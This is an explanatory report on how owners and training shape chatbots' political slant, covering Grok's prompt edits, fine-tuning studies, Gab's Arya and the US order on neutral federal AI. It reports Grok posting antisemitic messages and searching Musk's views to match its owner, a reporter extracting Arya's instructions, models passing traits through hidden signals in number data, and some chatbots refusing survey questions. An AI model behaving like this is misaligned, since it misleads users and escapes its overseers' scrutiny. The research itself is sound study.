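Over the weekend of 5–6 July, xAI added two instructions to the published prompt. One told Grok to treat opinions it found in the media as biased, and the other told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a milder instruction from two months earlier, which only warned Grok against deferring automatically to mainstream authority or media. After the July change, one user reported that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

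On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages. It linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism, named Adolf Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with it, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims the same day and suspended Grok's replies. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Some users had been goading it.

Three days later xAI apologized and gave a more specific cause. According to its statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI tested the instructions separately and blamed three of them. One was "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were to match the tone of the post Grok was answering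 and to keep its replies engaging and human. xAI said these lines led Grok to build on hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused.

The timing fits, because sixteen hours after the update was 3 p.m. Pacific time (6 p.m. Eastern) on 8 July, and Czopek reports that Grok disavowed its earlier posts at about that hour. The published line about politically incorrect claims had been live since the weekend, and it was back within days in the prompt of a newer model, Grok 4, apparently without leading to similar posts. So that line probably wasn't enough on its own to cause the posts, although many news reports blamed it.

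Outsiders can't check the rest of xAI's account. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison points out that the sentence about offending people isn't in the history of xAI's published prompts. The company was still more open than its competitors. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google disclosed nothing about the system prompts of their leading models. But a published prompt is an incomplete record if the company can also run unpublished instructions.

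### An answer that changed overnight

On 10 July, a day after xAI released Grok 4, an X user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization. It answered polarization fuelled by misinformation, and cited the World Economic Forum's report on global risks among other sources. Musk replied, "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning" (Latin Times, 2025). Grok's new answer, according to WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), was "low fertility rates", one of Musk's favourite subjects.

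Musk announced this intervention himself, so there is little doubt about the intention. It is less clear how xAI carried it out. News accounts of the next day's prompt describe general instructions about independence and distrust of the media, but none about fertility. The general instructions might have been enough to change Grok's answer, since it had based its first one on the kind of institutional source it was now instructed to distrust. Grok may also have found Musk's opinion while searching X.

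### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinion

In *Grok* (2025), Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The displayed reasoning showed Grok searching X for Musk's posts on the subject, with the explanation that his views "could provide context, given his influence". It then answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

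Willison doubted that a hidden instruction to follow Musk explained this behavior. Grok readily repeated its system prompt when asked, and neither the prompt nor the description of its search tool mentioned Musk. The prompt included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. Willison guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so treated his opinion as relevant when asked for its own. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ignored the one-word limit and produced a long comparison of both sides' arguments.

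AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) found the same behaviour on other subjects. When asked about the New York mayoral election, Grok wrote that one of Zohran Mamdani's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision". But in most of AFP's tests, it didn't refer to Musk.

xAI's explanation matched Willison's. The company said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for the views of xAI or Musk "to align itself with the company". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that a comment in the published prompt called this behaviour undesirable for a truth-seeking AI and promised a fix to the underlying model. In the meantime xAI added an instruction to answer from "independent analysis" and to disregard the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI and earlier versions of Grok.

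If this explanation is right, a model can pick up its owner's politics without anyone instructing it to, as long as it can identify its owner and has access to the owner's opinions. Musk publishes many of his on X.

### The New York Times analysis

In a September 2025 analysis, the Times tried to measure the effect of the published prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method and results. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its developer interface. Each time they used a system prompt that xAI had used at some point, and they collected thousands of answers. The questions stayed the same, so changes in their wording can't explain the shifts in Grok's answers.

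| Prompt in use | Instruction or change | Effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Prompt after the "white genocide" episode | Grok wouldn't say whether the left or the right had been more violent, citing a lack of "neutral statistics" |
| 6 July | Assume media viewpoints are biased; don't avoid politically incorrect claims | Grok associated the left with more violent incidents |
| 8 July | Line about politically incorrect claims removed | Answers moved significantly left |
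| 11 July | Be more independent; don't blindly trust mainstream media | Answers to more than half of the questions had moved right |

Grok's shift to the right by 11 July was mostly on government and the economy. Answers to about a third of the questions had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted by the statistics blog FlowingData. But Grok's answer on the number of genders moved right, from "potentially infinite" on 8 July to two by 11 July.

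A single left-right score would have hidden much of this, because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out. The heise online article *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the gap between Grok's positions on different subjects grew over the period.

On 15 July xAI restored the line about politically incorrect claims. Later adjustments moved Grok's answers back toward neutral, according to Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*.

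The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without the public version's system prompt. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This comparison of Grok with and without the prompt is the strongest evidence that the prompt caused the public version's slant. "Neutral" is relative here, since earlier questionnaire studies usually placed ChatGPT and Gemini left of centre.

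The analysis can't fully recreate what people saw on X, where Grok also drew on other users' posts and, for 16 hours in July, on instructions that xAI never published. The Times measured only the effect of the published prompts, which could be larger or smaller than the combined effect of all of xAI's interventions.

### Why a system prompt acts fast and bluntly

A language model produces each word based on all the text before it, which in every conversation includes the system prompt. When a company edits that prompt, the edit takes effect in the next conversation. An owner who wants different answers overnight will therefore probably change the prompt.

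The same mechanism makes it hard to control which answers the prompt affects. A sentence about biased media comes before a question about baseball as well as one about political violence, and the model has to determine whether it is relevant. In May, Grok often got this badly wrong. An instruction is also only a few words long, so the model fills in the rest from patterns in its training text. Much of the writing that people label "politically incorrect" is bigoted, so a company that asks for that style may get the bigotry too. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told NPR that models don't precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word.

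This may also explain why some answers moved left while others moved right. An instruction to distrust the media and think independently tells the model to rely less on what it finds and more on what it learned in training, without giving it a position on abortion. If what it learned leans left on social issues, the instruction could move its answers on those issues left. The Times didn't test this explanation. xAI could have written separate instructions for each subject, but it would have needed many of them, and they would have had to be openly partisan.

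eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who told the Times that Grok is "not that easy to control" and still criticizes Musk every day.

### Detecting changes from outside

Outsiders can sometimes detect an unannounced change of prompt. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a statistical test for this purpose. An auditor asks a chatbot the same open-ended questions several times on each of two dates. A second program turns every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor then averages the lists for each date and calculates how similar the two averages are.

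Some difference is normal, because a model's answers vary anyway. To find out how much, the auditor shuffles the answers to each question between the two dates and recalculates the similarity, many times over:

p = shuffles with a similarity at or below the real one / all shuffles

If 20 of 1,000 shuffles produce a similarity as low as the real one, p is 0.02. Kröger and Barkett treat a p below 0.05 as a sign that the prompt has changed.

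When run on Grok 4 with the system prompt that xAI had published, the test detected all 37 edited prompts and raised no false alarm in 13 comparisons where the prompt had stayed the same. Thirteen comparisons is a small sample, since a test with a true false-alarm rate of one in ten would still get through them without an error about a quarter of the time. The test shows only that something changed, so a person still has to read the answers to see whether they moved left or right. A new version of the model could also trigger it.

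Regular tests of this kind would have been useful in 2025. xAI published the instructions about media bias and politically incorrect claims as its own policy, but it attributed the February and May changes to employees and the 7 July changes to outdated code. When Grok's answers about Musk and Trump softened in April, outsiders had only the answers themselves as evidence.

### Whether xAI was correcting a slant

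Musk argues that Grok started out with a slant from its training text and that journalists' accounts reinforced it, so xAI had to push the other way to reach neutral. The claim about training text has good support. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every training collection they examined, and Rozado's early tests put Grok close to ChatGPT. Using a system prompt to counter such a lean isn't suspicious in itself, since Anthropic also asks for balance in its prompt. Several of xAI's published instructions, such as the one to represent all sides, would suit any company aiming for neutrality.

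The way xAI chose its corrections is harder to defend. A company that wanted to remove an inherited slant would measure it across many subjects, adjust the model and measure again. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the document in which other companies describe a model's training and test results. The corrections that outsiders can trace began with single answers that annoyed Musk. The statement about political violence that he complained about was accurate, and the answer Grok gave after the new instructions fitted the evidence less well.

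The Times results also fit poorly with the idea that the changes simply corrected a left slant. If Grok had leaned left on every subject, removing the slant should have moved most of its answers towards the middle, but its answers on social questions moved further left. Musk could reply that the version without the public prompt resembled ChatGPT, and so had the slant he wanted to remove. Whether the July prompts brought Grok closer to neutrality or pushed it past neutrality then depends on what one counts as neutral, but that disagreement can't excuse a less accurate answer to a factual question.

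### Grok after 2025

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model, Grok. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared it with Wikipedia and looked for a licence notice that seems to mark articles Grok adapted closely from Wikipedia. The notice was missing from 93 percent of the articles on controversial topics, compared with 56 percent overall, so Grok had apparently rewritten the controversial ones more heavily. For example, Wikipedia's article on masculism cites scholars who consider the movement anti-feminist, while Grokipedia's describes the movement's core claims as based on "verifiable statistics". The study infers from such edits that Grok's instructions have an ideological bent.

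*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) gives a subtler example. Where Wikipedia reports neutrally that Ohio's governor Mike DeWine signed an abortion ban, Grokipedia introduces him as a "longstanding pro-life advocate". A program that classifies political text rated the Grokipedia sentence as almost certainly supportive of conservatives. The description may well be accurate, so the two differ in emphasis. AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, so its emphasis can reach other companies' answers.

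The chatbot itself didn't become reliably Republican. The conservative site PJ Media (2025) complained in November that Grok had recommended voting for every Democrat on a sample ballot from Virginia. The evidence was a handful of screenshots, but conservatives had little reason to invent them. Grok's results in the 2026 tests were also mixed. It was fairly even across topics in the Washington Post's test but clearly conservative on migration in the Swedish one.

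By June 2026 Grok had become a product of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and by October news reports were calling its developer SpaceXAI. In August SpaceX bought the coding company Cursor for $60 billion. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) relays a report that Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind". Musk remained in charge after the reorganization, so he kept the influence he had in 2025.

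Convovo's election study provides the most informative recent evidence about where Grok's slant comes from. Excluding refusals, Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92 percent of its answers. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that Grok picked a Republican in 952 of 1,437 responses, or 66 percent, and refused 375 times. When the researchers turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of 479 races, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 43.

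Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) describes a smaller test without search, covering 30 races. GPT still picked the Democrat 24 times. Grok refused 27 times and picked the Democrat in the other three. Tapan Parikh, who led the study, concludes that GPT's preference comes largely from the trained model, while Grok's comes mainly from what it searches for and which sources it uses. Three picks are far too few to show that Grok has an underlying Democratic lean, and its refusals don't rule out a preference. But the contrast is good evidence that the two models reached their one-sided picks in different ways.

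The researchers also noticed that a request to Grok's developer interface carried about 1,240 extra tokens (roughly 900 English words) that they could neither see nor remove. The hidden text may contain political instructions, or it may only describe Grok's search tools. If xAI was already adding such text in 2025, the version that the Times tested without the public prompt still had instructions.

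## Models fine-tuned to hold a political position

The changes to Grok that outsiders can trace best were edits to its system prompt. Fine-tuning instead adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so the effect lasts through every later conversation, even with a different system prompt or none.

A company can delete a bad sentence from a prompt in minutes, but to undo fine-tuning it has to retrain the model or go back to an older version. Fine-tuning also leaves no written instruction that outsiders could read. Because the same weights produce every answer, training on one subject can change the answers on another without the developer noticing.

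### Rozado's left-wing and right-wing models

In an early demonstration, Rozado trained two experimental models, LeftwingGPT on left-leaning text and RightwingGPT on right-leaning text. Phan and colleagues describe this training as lightweight. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado compared the two with 20 ordinary chat models on four measures. On the combined results, both were closer to the extremes than any of the ordinary models.

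Each model showed its intended slant on three of the measures: questionnaires, policy recommendations and the tone of what it wrote about 290 public figures. For the fourth, vocabulary, Rozado collected two-word phrases that Democrats in Congress use much more than Republicans, such as "gun violence", and phrases with the reverse pattern, such as "southern border". LeftwingGPT clearly favored the Democratic phrases, but RightwingGPT favored the Republican ones only slightly.

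LeftwingGPT may be the more slanted of the two. Rozado also suggests the Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English. If so, this measure would make ordinary chatbots look more Democratic than they are.

### Opinions learned from economics and country music

Fine-tuning a model on openly political text unsurprisingly makes it political. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether text that looks harmless can do the same. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on small sets of questions and answers, each on one subject.

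The economics sets used 200 technical questions, such as what determines the best tax base. Claude Opus 4 wrote a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each. The right-leaning answer on taxes favoured a narrow base and low rates to protect incentives, while the left-leaning one favoured taxing capital and wealth. All three were in dry academic prose, and the instructions banned any mention of parties, politicians or culture-war topics. The researchers also made versions of the sets with the same answers rewritten in an assistant's chatty style.

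Each music set had 100 questions. The answer to a question about choosing between country and hip-hop is "Country every time" in one set and "Hip-hop, hands down" in the other. Six AI models labelled the answers blind. They often labelled them neutral, but when they picked a side, they agreed with the researchers 91 percent of the time. Every set passed OpenAI's automatic screening of fine-tuning data.

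The researchers then gave the models the Political Compass Test and, in German, the 38 statements of the 2021 Wahl-O-Mat.

| Training data | Economic score | Social score | Closest German party | Agreement with the AfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GPT-4.1) | −8.4 | −8.1 | Greens, 86% | 24% |
| Left-leaning economics | −10.0 | −9.5 | Die Linke, 93% | 18% |
| Balanced economics | −3.5 | −5.7 | Greens, 78% | 34% |
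| Right-leaning economics | −4.0 | −6.6 | Greens, 75% | 34% |
| Right-leaning economics, chatty style | +1.4 | −6.0 | FDP, 77% | 50% |
| Left-coded music | −9.6 | −8.8 | Die Linke, 92% | 18% |
| Right-coded music | +3.4 | +6.1 | AfD, 89% | 89% |

The model in the last row had agreed most with the Greens, but after it was fine-tuned on 100 short answers about songs and singers, it agreed most with the far-right AfD. It also moved from the libertarian to the authoritarian half of the political compass.

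The balanced economics answers are harder to interpret, because they moved the model slightly further right than the right-leaning answers did. Graham and colleagues point out that GPT-4.1 starts so far left that balanced answers are to its right. But fine-tuning on non-political data can also move these scores. When Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on eight datasets, half of them political, the non-political datasets shifted Political Compass scores about as often as the political ones did.

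The distance from ordinary GPT-4.1 therefore mixes the effect of the opinions with the effect of fine-tuning itself. Comparing the left and right versions of each set is safer, because both answer the same questions in a similar style. On the economic scale, the two versions ended up 6 points apart for academic economics, 10 for chatty economics and 13 for music, and fine-tuning itself can't explain those gaps.

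Graham and colleagues also used 1,506 questions from Pew polls and measured how closely each model's answers resembled those of Democrats and Republicans, on a scale where 1 means identical. Ordinary GPT-4.1 was closer to Democrats by 0.047. Fine-tuning on the balanced economics answers reduced this gap to 0.034, and fine-tuning on the right-leaning ones reduced it to 0.008, so the right-leaning set did have the larger effect here.

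The right-coded music model resembled Republicans more than Democrats, by 0.058. Its resemblance to Democrats fell from 0.709 to 0.619, while its resemblance to Republicans rose only from 0.662 to 0.677, so most of the shift was away from Democrats. It also resembled the public as a whole less than the original model did.

### How a narrow lesson spreads

To see how far the opinions spread, the researchers asked questions in ten categories outside the training subject and had a judge model score each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left):

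shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

The model trained on left-leaning economics moved 0.24 to the left on new economics questions, 0.23 on health and 0.19 on criminal justice. Its answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed.

A plausible explanation is that the model learned in pretraining which opinions tend to appear together. People who praise country music and complain about filthy lyrics online are probably more likely than others to express conservative views. Fine-tuning on the musical opinions makes the model more likely to write like that kind of person, and so to express the person's other opinions. Graham and colleagues think the model infers an identity in roughly this way, but they haven't established the cause. This explanation fits the result of fine-tuning on text in the voice of a classical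 music snob, which moved the model right on some subjects and left on the environment, a mix of views a snobbish professor might hold.

On questions such as which way to turn at a fork, GPT-4.1 chose right 45 percent of the time before training on left-leaning economics and 36 percent afterward. A political identity wouldn't explain this change, so the training apparently also strengthened a simple association between words.

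The music answers are arguably not harmless. One recommends country singers for children because their lyrics "aren't filthy", which is partly a moral judgement. The same objection applies to a set of 50 workplace answers in the voice of a human-resources consultant, which take sides on pronouns and office attendance. Training on them moved GPT-4.1 left about 90 percent as far as training on left-leaning economics did.

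The most convincing evidence for practical purposes comes from a set of 62 business questions, such as whether a company should issue bonds or borrow from a bank, because a real company could easily train on something similar. The left and right versions of this set each moved the model about three-quarters as far as the academic economics did. A company could give its chatbot a political slant without meaning to, so a slanted chatbot is not in itself proof of deliberate tuning.

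The evidence from a second model, Google's Gemma 3, is weaker. Training on left-leaning economics shifted it 0.087 to the left, but training on right-leaning economics shifted it only 0.039 to the right. Balanced economics shifted it further right (0.060), and accurate answers about food safety shifted it nearly as far right as the right-leaning economics did (0.032). Gemma's small shift to the right may therefore come from training on dry, technical prose, but that can't explain its shift to the left.

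### What a prompt could not reproduce

Graham and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting by putting five of the training examples in GPT-4.1's system prompt, along with an instruction to keep the same perspective on all topics, "not just economics". With right-leaning examples, the prompt produced a shift of 0.21 on economics questions, compared with 0.26 from fine-tuning. On the other subjects, the prompt had very little effect, while fine-tuning moved the model substantially.

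The contrast was much smaller with left-leaning examples, where the prompt had roughly three-quarters of fine-tuning's effect on other subjects. GPT-4.1 already leaned left, so it may have been easier to shift in that direction. The comparison also favours fine-tuning, which used all 200 examples and went through them four times. A prompt with more examples might have had a larger effect.

Fine-tuning also made answers more extreme. The researchers wrote 85 provocative prompts on far-right themes and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for extremity. Ordinary GPT-4.1 scored 0.09, the right-leaning economics model 0.28 and the right-coded music model 0.65. One of the economics models attributed most of the gap in IQ scores between Black and white Americans to genes, a subject on which ordinary GPT-4.1 had been dismissive. On a matching set of far-left prompts, fine-tuning on left-leaning economics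 raised the score from 0.11 to 0.37. Many of these prompts invited an extreme answer, so the scores don't show how often ordinary users would see one.

The political models' scores on a standard maths test stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so a developer who checked only general ability could easily miss these shifts. Mixing an equal number of ordinary questions and answers into the training data halved the left-leaning economics model's shift and nearly removed the right-leaning model's, which remained significant in only two of the ten categories.

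### Gab's Arya

Gab set out to give its chatbot, Arya, a political slant. Thalen's *‘Based AI’* reports that Gab's chief executive, Andrew Torba, urged Christians to enter an AI "arms race" because he thought every existing system was skewed towards liberal views. *Gab AI*, an article by FCAS, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, quotes a 2025 email in which Torba told users that only Arya consistently tested as right-wing on the Political Compass.

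An independent test largely supports Torba's claim about Arya. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with the Political Compass Test and a Pew quiz. Arya was the most conservative on both Political Compass scales, and the Pew quiz put it in the group furthest to the right. It also rated Democrats 20 and Republicans 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, while nearly all the others rated both parties 50 or didn't answer.

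Arya was also erratic. The researchers asked every question three times, and Arya gave inconsistent answers to 42.5 percent of them. It sometimes garbled the options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree".

Brookings attributes the conservative answers to fine-tuning, but it inferred this from the answers themselves. FCAS found no public information on how Gab had trained or fine-tuned Arya, although its article says an early version learned from posts on Gab. At first, Arya's slant came at least partly from a system prompt. Gilbert reports in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that when a reporter prompted Arya to reveal its instructions, it listed positions to hold, including opposition to vaccines and the belief that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated.

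Arya nevertheless gave left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones in the Washington Post's test. Gab didn't answer the Post's questions, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely one is that the two tests reached different versions of the product. Brookings used the paid chatbot, where Gab's own instructions would apply. Schaul used the developer interface and supplied a different system prompt, which may have replaced Gab's. If Arya's conservatism came mainly from instructions, replacing them would have removed most of it, much as Grok's answers were more neutral without xAI's public prompt. Giving Arya the Brookings questions through the developer interface would test this.

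The tasks also differed. A model that learned to give conservative answers when choosing from options such as "strongly agree" might still write arguments like its base model. If Gab fine-tuned Arya on conservative answers mixed with a lot of ordinary material, the mixture could also have weakened the effect, as it did for right-leaning economics. Or Gab may have moved Arya to a different base model in the months between the tests. Inconsistency in Arya's answers is a less likely explanation, because the overall shares hardly changed when the Post repeated its questions.

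An owner's visible changes to a chatbot can have little effect on its political slant. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, runs on technology from the AI search company Perplexity, and Truth Social seemed to have changed little except the choice of sources. The chatbot's answers cited conservative outlets, but it scored left of centre on both Political Compass scales.

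### How one model's slant can pass to another

Developers often train a model on answers written by another model, because that is cheaper than paying people to write them. The trained model can pick up the other model's slant, just as models trained on WildChat seem to have picked up GPT-3.5's neutral answers.

The music experiment suggests that developers can't prevent this just by removing political questions from the training data, because GPT-4.1 picked up political opinions from answers about songs. Claude wrote those answers, so the experiment also shows that opinions can pass between unrelated models. However, the researchers had asked Claude to write in particular voices, so the opinions weren't necessarily Claude's usual ones.

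Cloud, Le and colleagues also describe a hidden form of transmission in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Nature, 2026). They instructed a model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy began to name owls as its favourite animal much more often, although the fine-tuning data contained no text about animals. A model could pass on harmful behaviour in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

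This generally worked only if both models came from the same base model. The numbers carry slight statistical traces of the first model's weights, not a hidden meaning that a person could decode. Learning to reproduce those traces makes a second model more like the first if both started from the same weights. There is no reason to expect the same adjustment to produce a love of owls in a model with different weights. Graham and colleagues had Claude write their training answers partly so that hidden transmission couldn't explain their results.

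The owl experiments weren't about politics, but a political slant could plausibly pass from one model to another in the same way. The risk would be greatest when a company trains a new version of a model on an older version's answers, or when several developers build on the same open model and train on one another's outputs. Between models with unrelated bases, a slant would have to pass through the content or style of the training text.

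### Training a slant away

The same tools can push a model towards even-handedness, as Phan and colleagues showed with Qwen3-14B in May 2026. Their method, Political Consistency Training, rewards balanced answers, and the obvious way for a model to earn such a reward is to become equally vague about everything. To prevent this, the reward on questions about balance multiplies two scores:

reward = score for balance × score for helpfulness

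Suppose a vague answer earns the full 1 for balance but only 0.1 for helpfulness, giving it a reward of 0.1. A useful answer that leans slightly to one side might earn 0.7 for balance and 1 for helpfulness, giving it a reward of 0.7. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the model gains little from evasion. On a separate set of training prompts, the reward depends on helpfulness alone.

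Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers during training. The researchers used GPT-5.5 as the judge for the final test, so that the fine-tuned model couldn't do well just by learning Gemini's preferences. In that test, they asked for praise and criticism of 50 pairs of opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan.

| Model | Even-handed rhetoric | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
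| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Although Qwen is a small model, after training it did better than every leading model in the test. It still scored well below 100 percent for rhetoric, so the judge still found differences in how it treated the two sides. The second column measures how useful each answer was on its own, so it doesn't show whether a model helped both sides equally.

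Anthropic's paired prompts do test that, and the researchers had not used them in training. The model's score on them rose from 82 to 98 percent, compared with 91 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90 percent for GPT-5.5. A system prompt alone achieved less. With Anthropic's published even-handedness instructions, the rhetoric became more balanced, but the answers became less helpful by about as much.

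The training was meant only to produce political balance, but like the economics lessons, it also affected other subjects. Before the training, Qwen's choices between hypothetical outcomes implied that it valued the lives of white people above those of every other racial group tested. Afterwards, its valuations were much closer to equal.

For each topic, Gemini wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, and the training treated the point halfway between them as neutral. That point is neutral only if the two answers lean equally far. If the left-leaning answer sits at −3 on a scale where 0 is neutral and the right-leaning one sits at +1, the midpoint is −1, and the model learns to treat a mild left slant as neutral. Phan and colleagues checked the examples for this problem but didn't compare them with examples written by people.

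Phan and colleagues took their topics mainly from American politics and tested single answers, so the results may not hold elsewhere or over a long conversation. The training also moved the model's own policy preferences slightly towards the centre, though that wasn't its aim. The researchers note that the midpoint on an issue needn't be what most people want, and suggest that developers could instead aim for the conclusions of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that deliberates before making recommendations.

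## The US order on ideological neutrality in federal AI

Phan and colleagues made a model more even-handed by retraining it, while the US government is trying to get even-handed models through its purchasing. On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". Most large American AI companies sell to the government or would like to, so the order put the same political pressure on many of them at once.

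### What the order requires

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), binds the heads of federal agencies. Companies may still sell any model to customers outside the federal government. The order is therefore much narrower than China's content rules, which apply to chatbots that the public uses.

The first principle is truth-seeking. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

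The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

The word "intentionally" greatly narrows the ban on encoded judgments. If a model leans left because its web text did, and the company never corrected it, nobody encoded that lean on purpose. Read literally, the ban fits Musk's instructions to Grok better than it fits the unplanned lean that most studies measure. But xAI could reply that it had published many of those instructions, so users could find them.

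The order also directed the White House budget office to let companies meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or test results. It's unclear how far such disclosure goes toward compliance. Gab openly advertises its chatbot Arya as conservative, but Arya would presumably still fail the first part of the principle, which calls for a nonpartisan tool, however much Gab disclosed.

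If an agency ends a contract because the company didn't fix a noncompliant model within a reasonable time, the company pays for the model's removal. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

### From the order to contract terms

The budget office took 141 days to write guidance that was due in 120. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the office's director, Russell Vought, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. New contracts for language models must include the principles, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable. National security systems are exempt, as are models that agencies get under a free open-source licence, although Vought encourages agencies to check these too. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

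Vought's version of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies then wrote quite different terms of their own.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, includes a clause that goes further than the order. It says a model's default behaviour must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", even unintentionally, so a slant learned from web text would count. Contractors must test for bias, give the department summary results on request, and correct any systematic bias the department finds at their own expense. If they don't, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract.

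This clause is hard to apply together with the department's own truth-seeking requirement. For example, an accurate answer about the causes of climate change puts the view that humans aren't responsible at a disadvantage. A contractor would have to guess which requirement the department cares about more.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, changed its terms repeatedly. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), again named DEI as a dogma. It also banned intentionally encoded ideological judgments, without the order's exception for judgments that users request or can find out about. The June draft dropped the reference to DEI but kept the principles, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Palantir, Microsoft and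 Nvidia were among the companies that objected to that draft, as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It dropped most of the neutrality language, including the ban on partisan judgments (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that put accuracy and objectivity first. The removal costs they could owe after a termination can't exceed 25 percent of the affected order. The law firm Wiley expects a formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026), so the wording could change again.

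The Pentagon took the opposite approach a day later. Its memo of 20 October reminded military buyers that compliance with both principles is mandatory, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). The memo came with template contract language that each part of the department can adapt to the risks of a particular purchase.

A company that sells one model to three agencies may therefore face three different standards of neutrality. The order's pressure on companies is thus less uniform than its text implies.

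### Whether the models moved together

Brookings looked for signs that chatbots had changed with the politics in Washington. It tested ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini, Grok, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. The test included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025, so at least some of the testing took place more than two months after the order.

The researchers used the Political Compass Test and a 16-question Pew quiz that sorts people into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". They copied the wording of Rozado's 2024 study, which asks a model for "a sense of your preferences". They asked each question three times, in a new chat each time, and used the most common answer. If a chatbot refused, they told it up to five more times to pick an option. They then compared the results with Rozado's.

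The mainstream chatbots that answered were still left of centre, and Brookings found no evidence that any except Grok had become meaningfully more conservative. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass, but its result on the Pew quiz was "establishment liberal".

The order is a poor explanation for the shift in Grok, the only mainstream model that clearly moved. The New York Times traced changes that xAI made to Grok between May and mid-July 2025, before Trump signed the order. Musk was already pushing the model to change, and several of the changes followed his own complaints.

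The finding of little change rests mainly on ChatGPT, Llama and Claude Sonnet 4, three of the seven models tested. Arya and Truth Search are explicitly conservative products, so they can't show how mainstream companies reacted. Gemini consistently refused to answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than Claude Sonnet 4.

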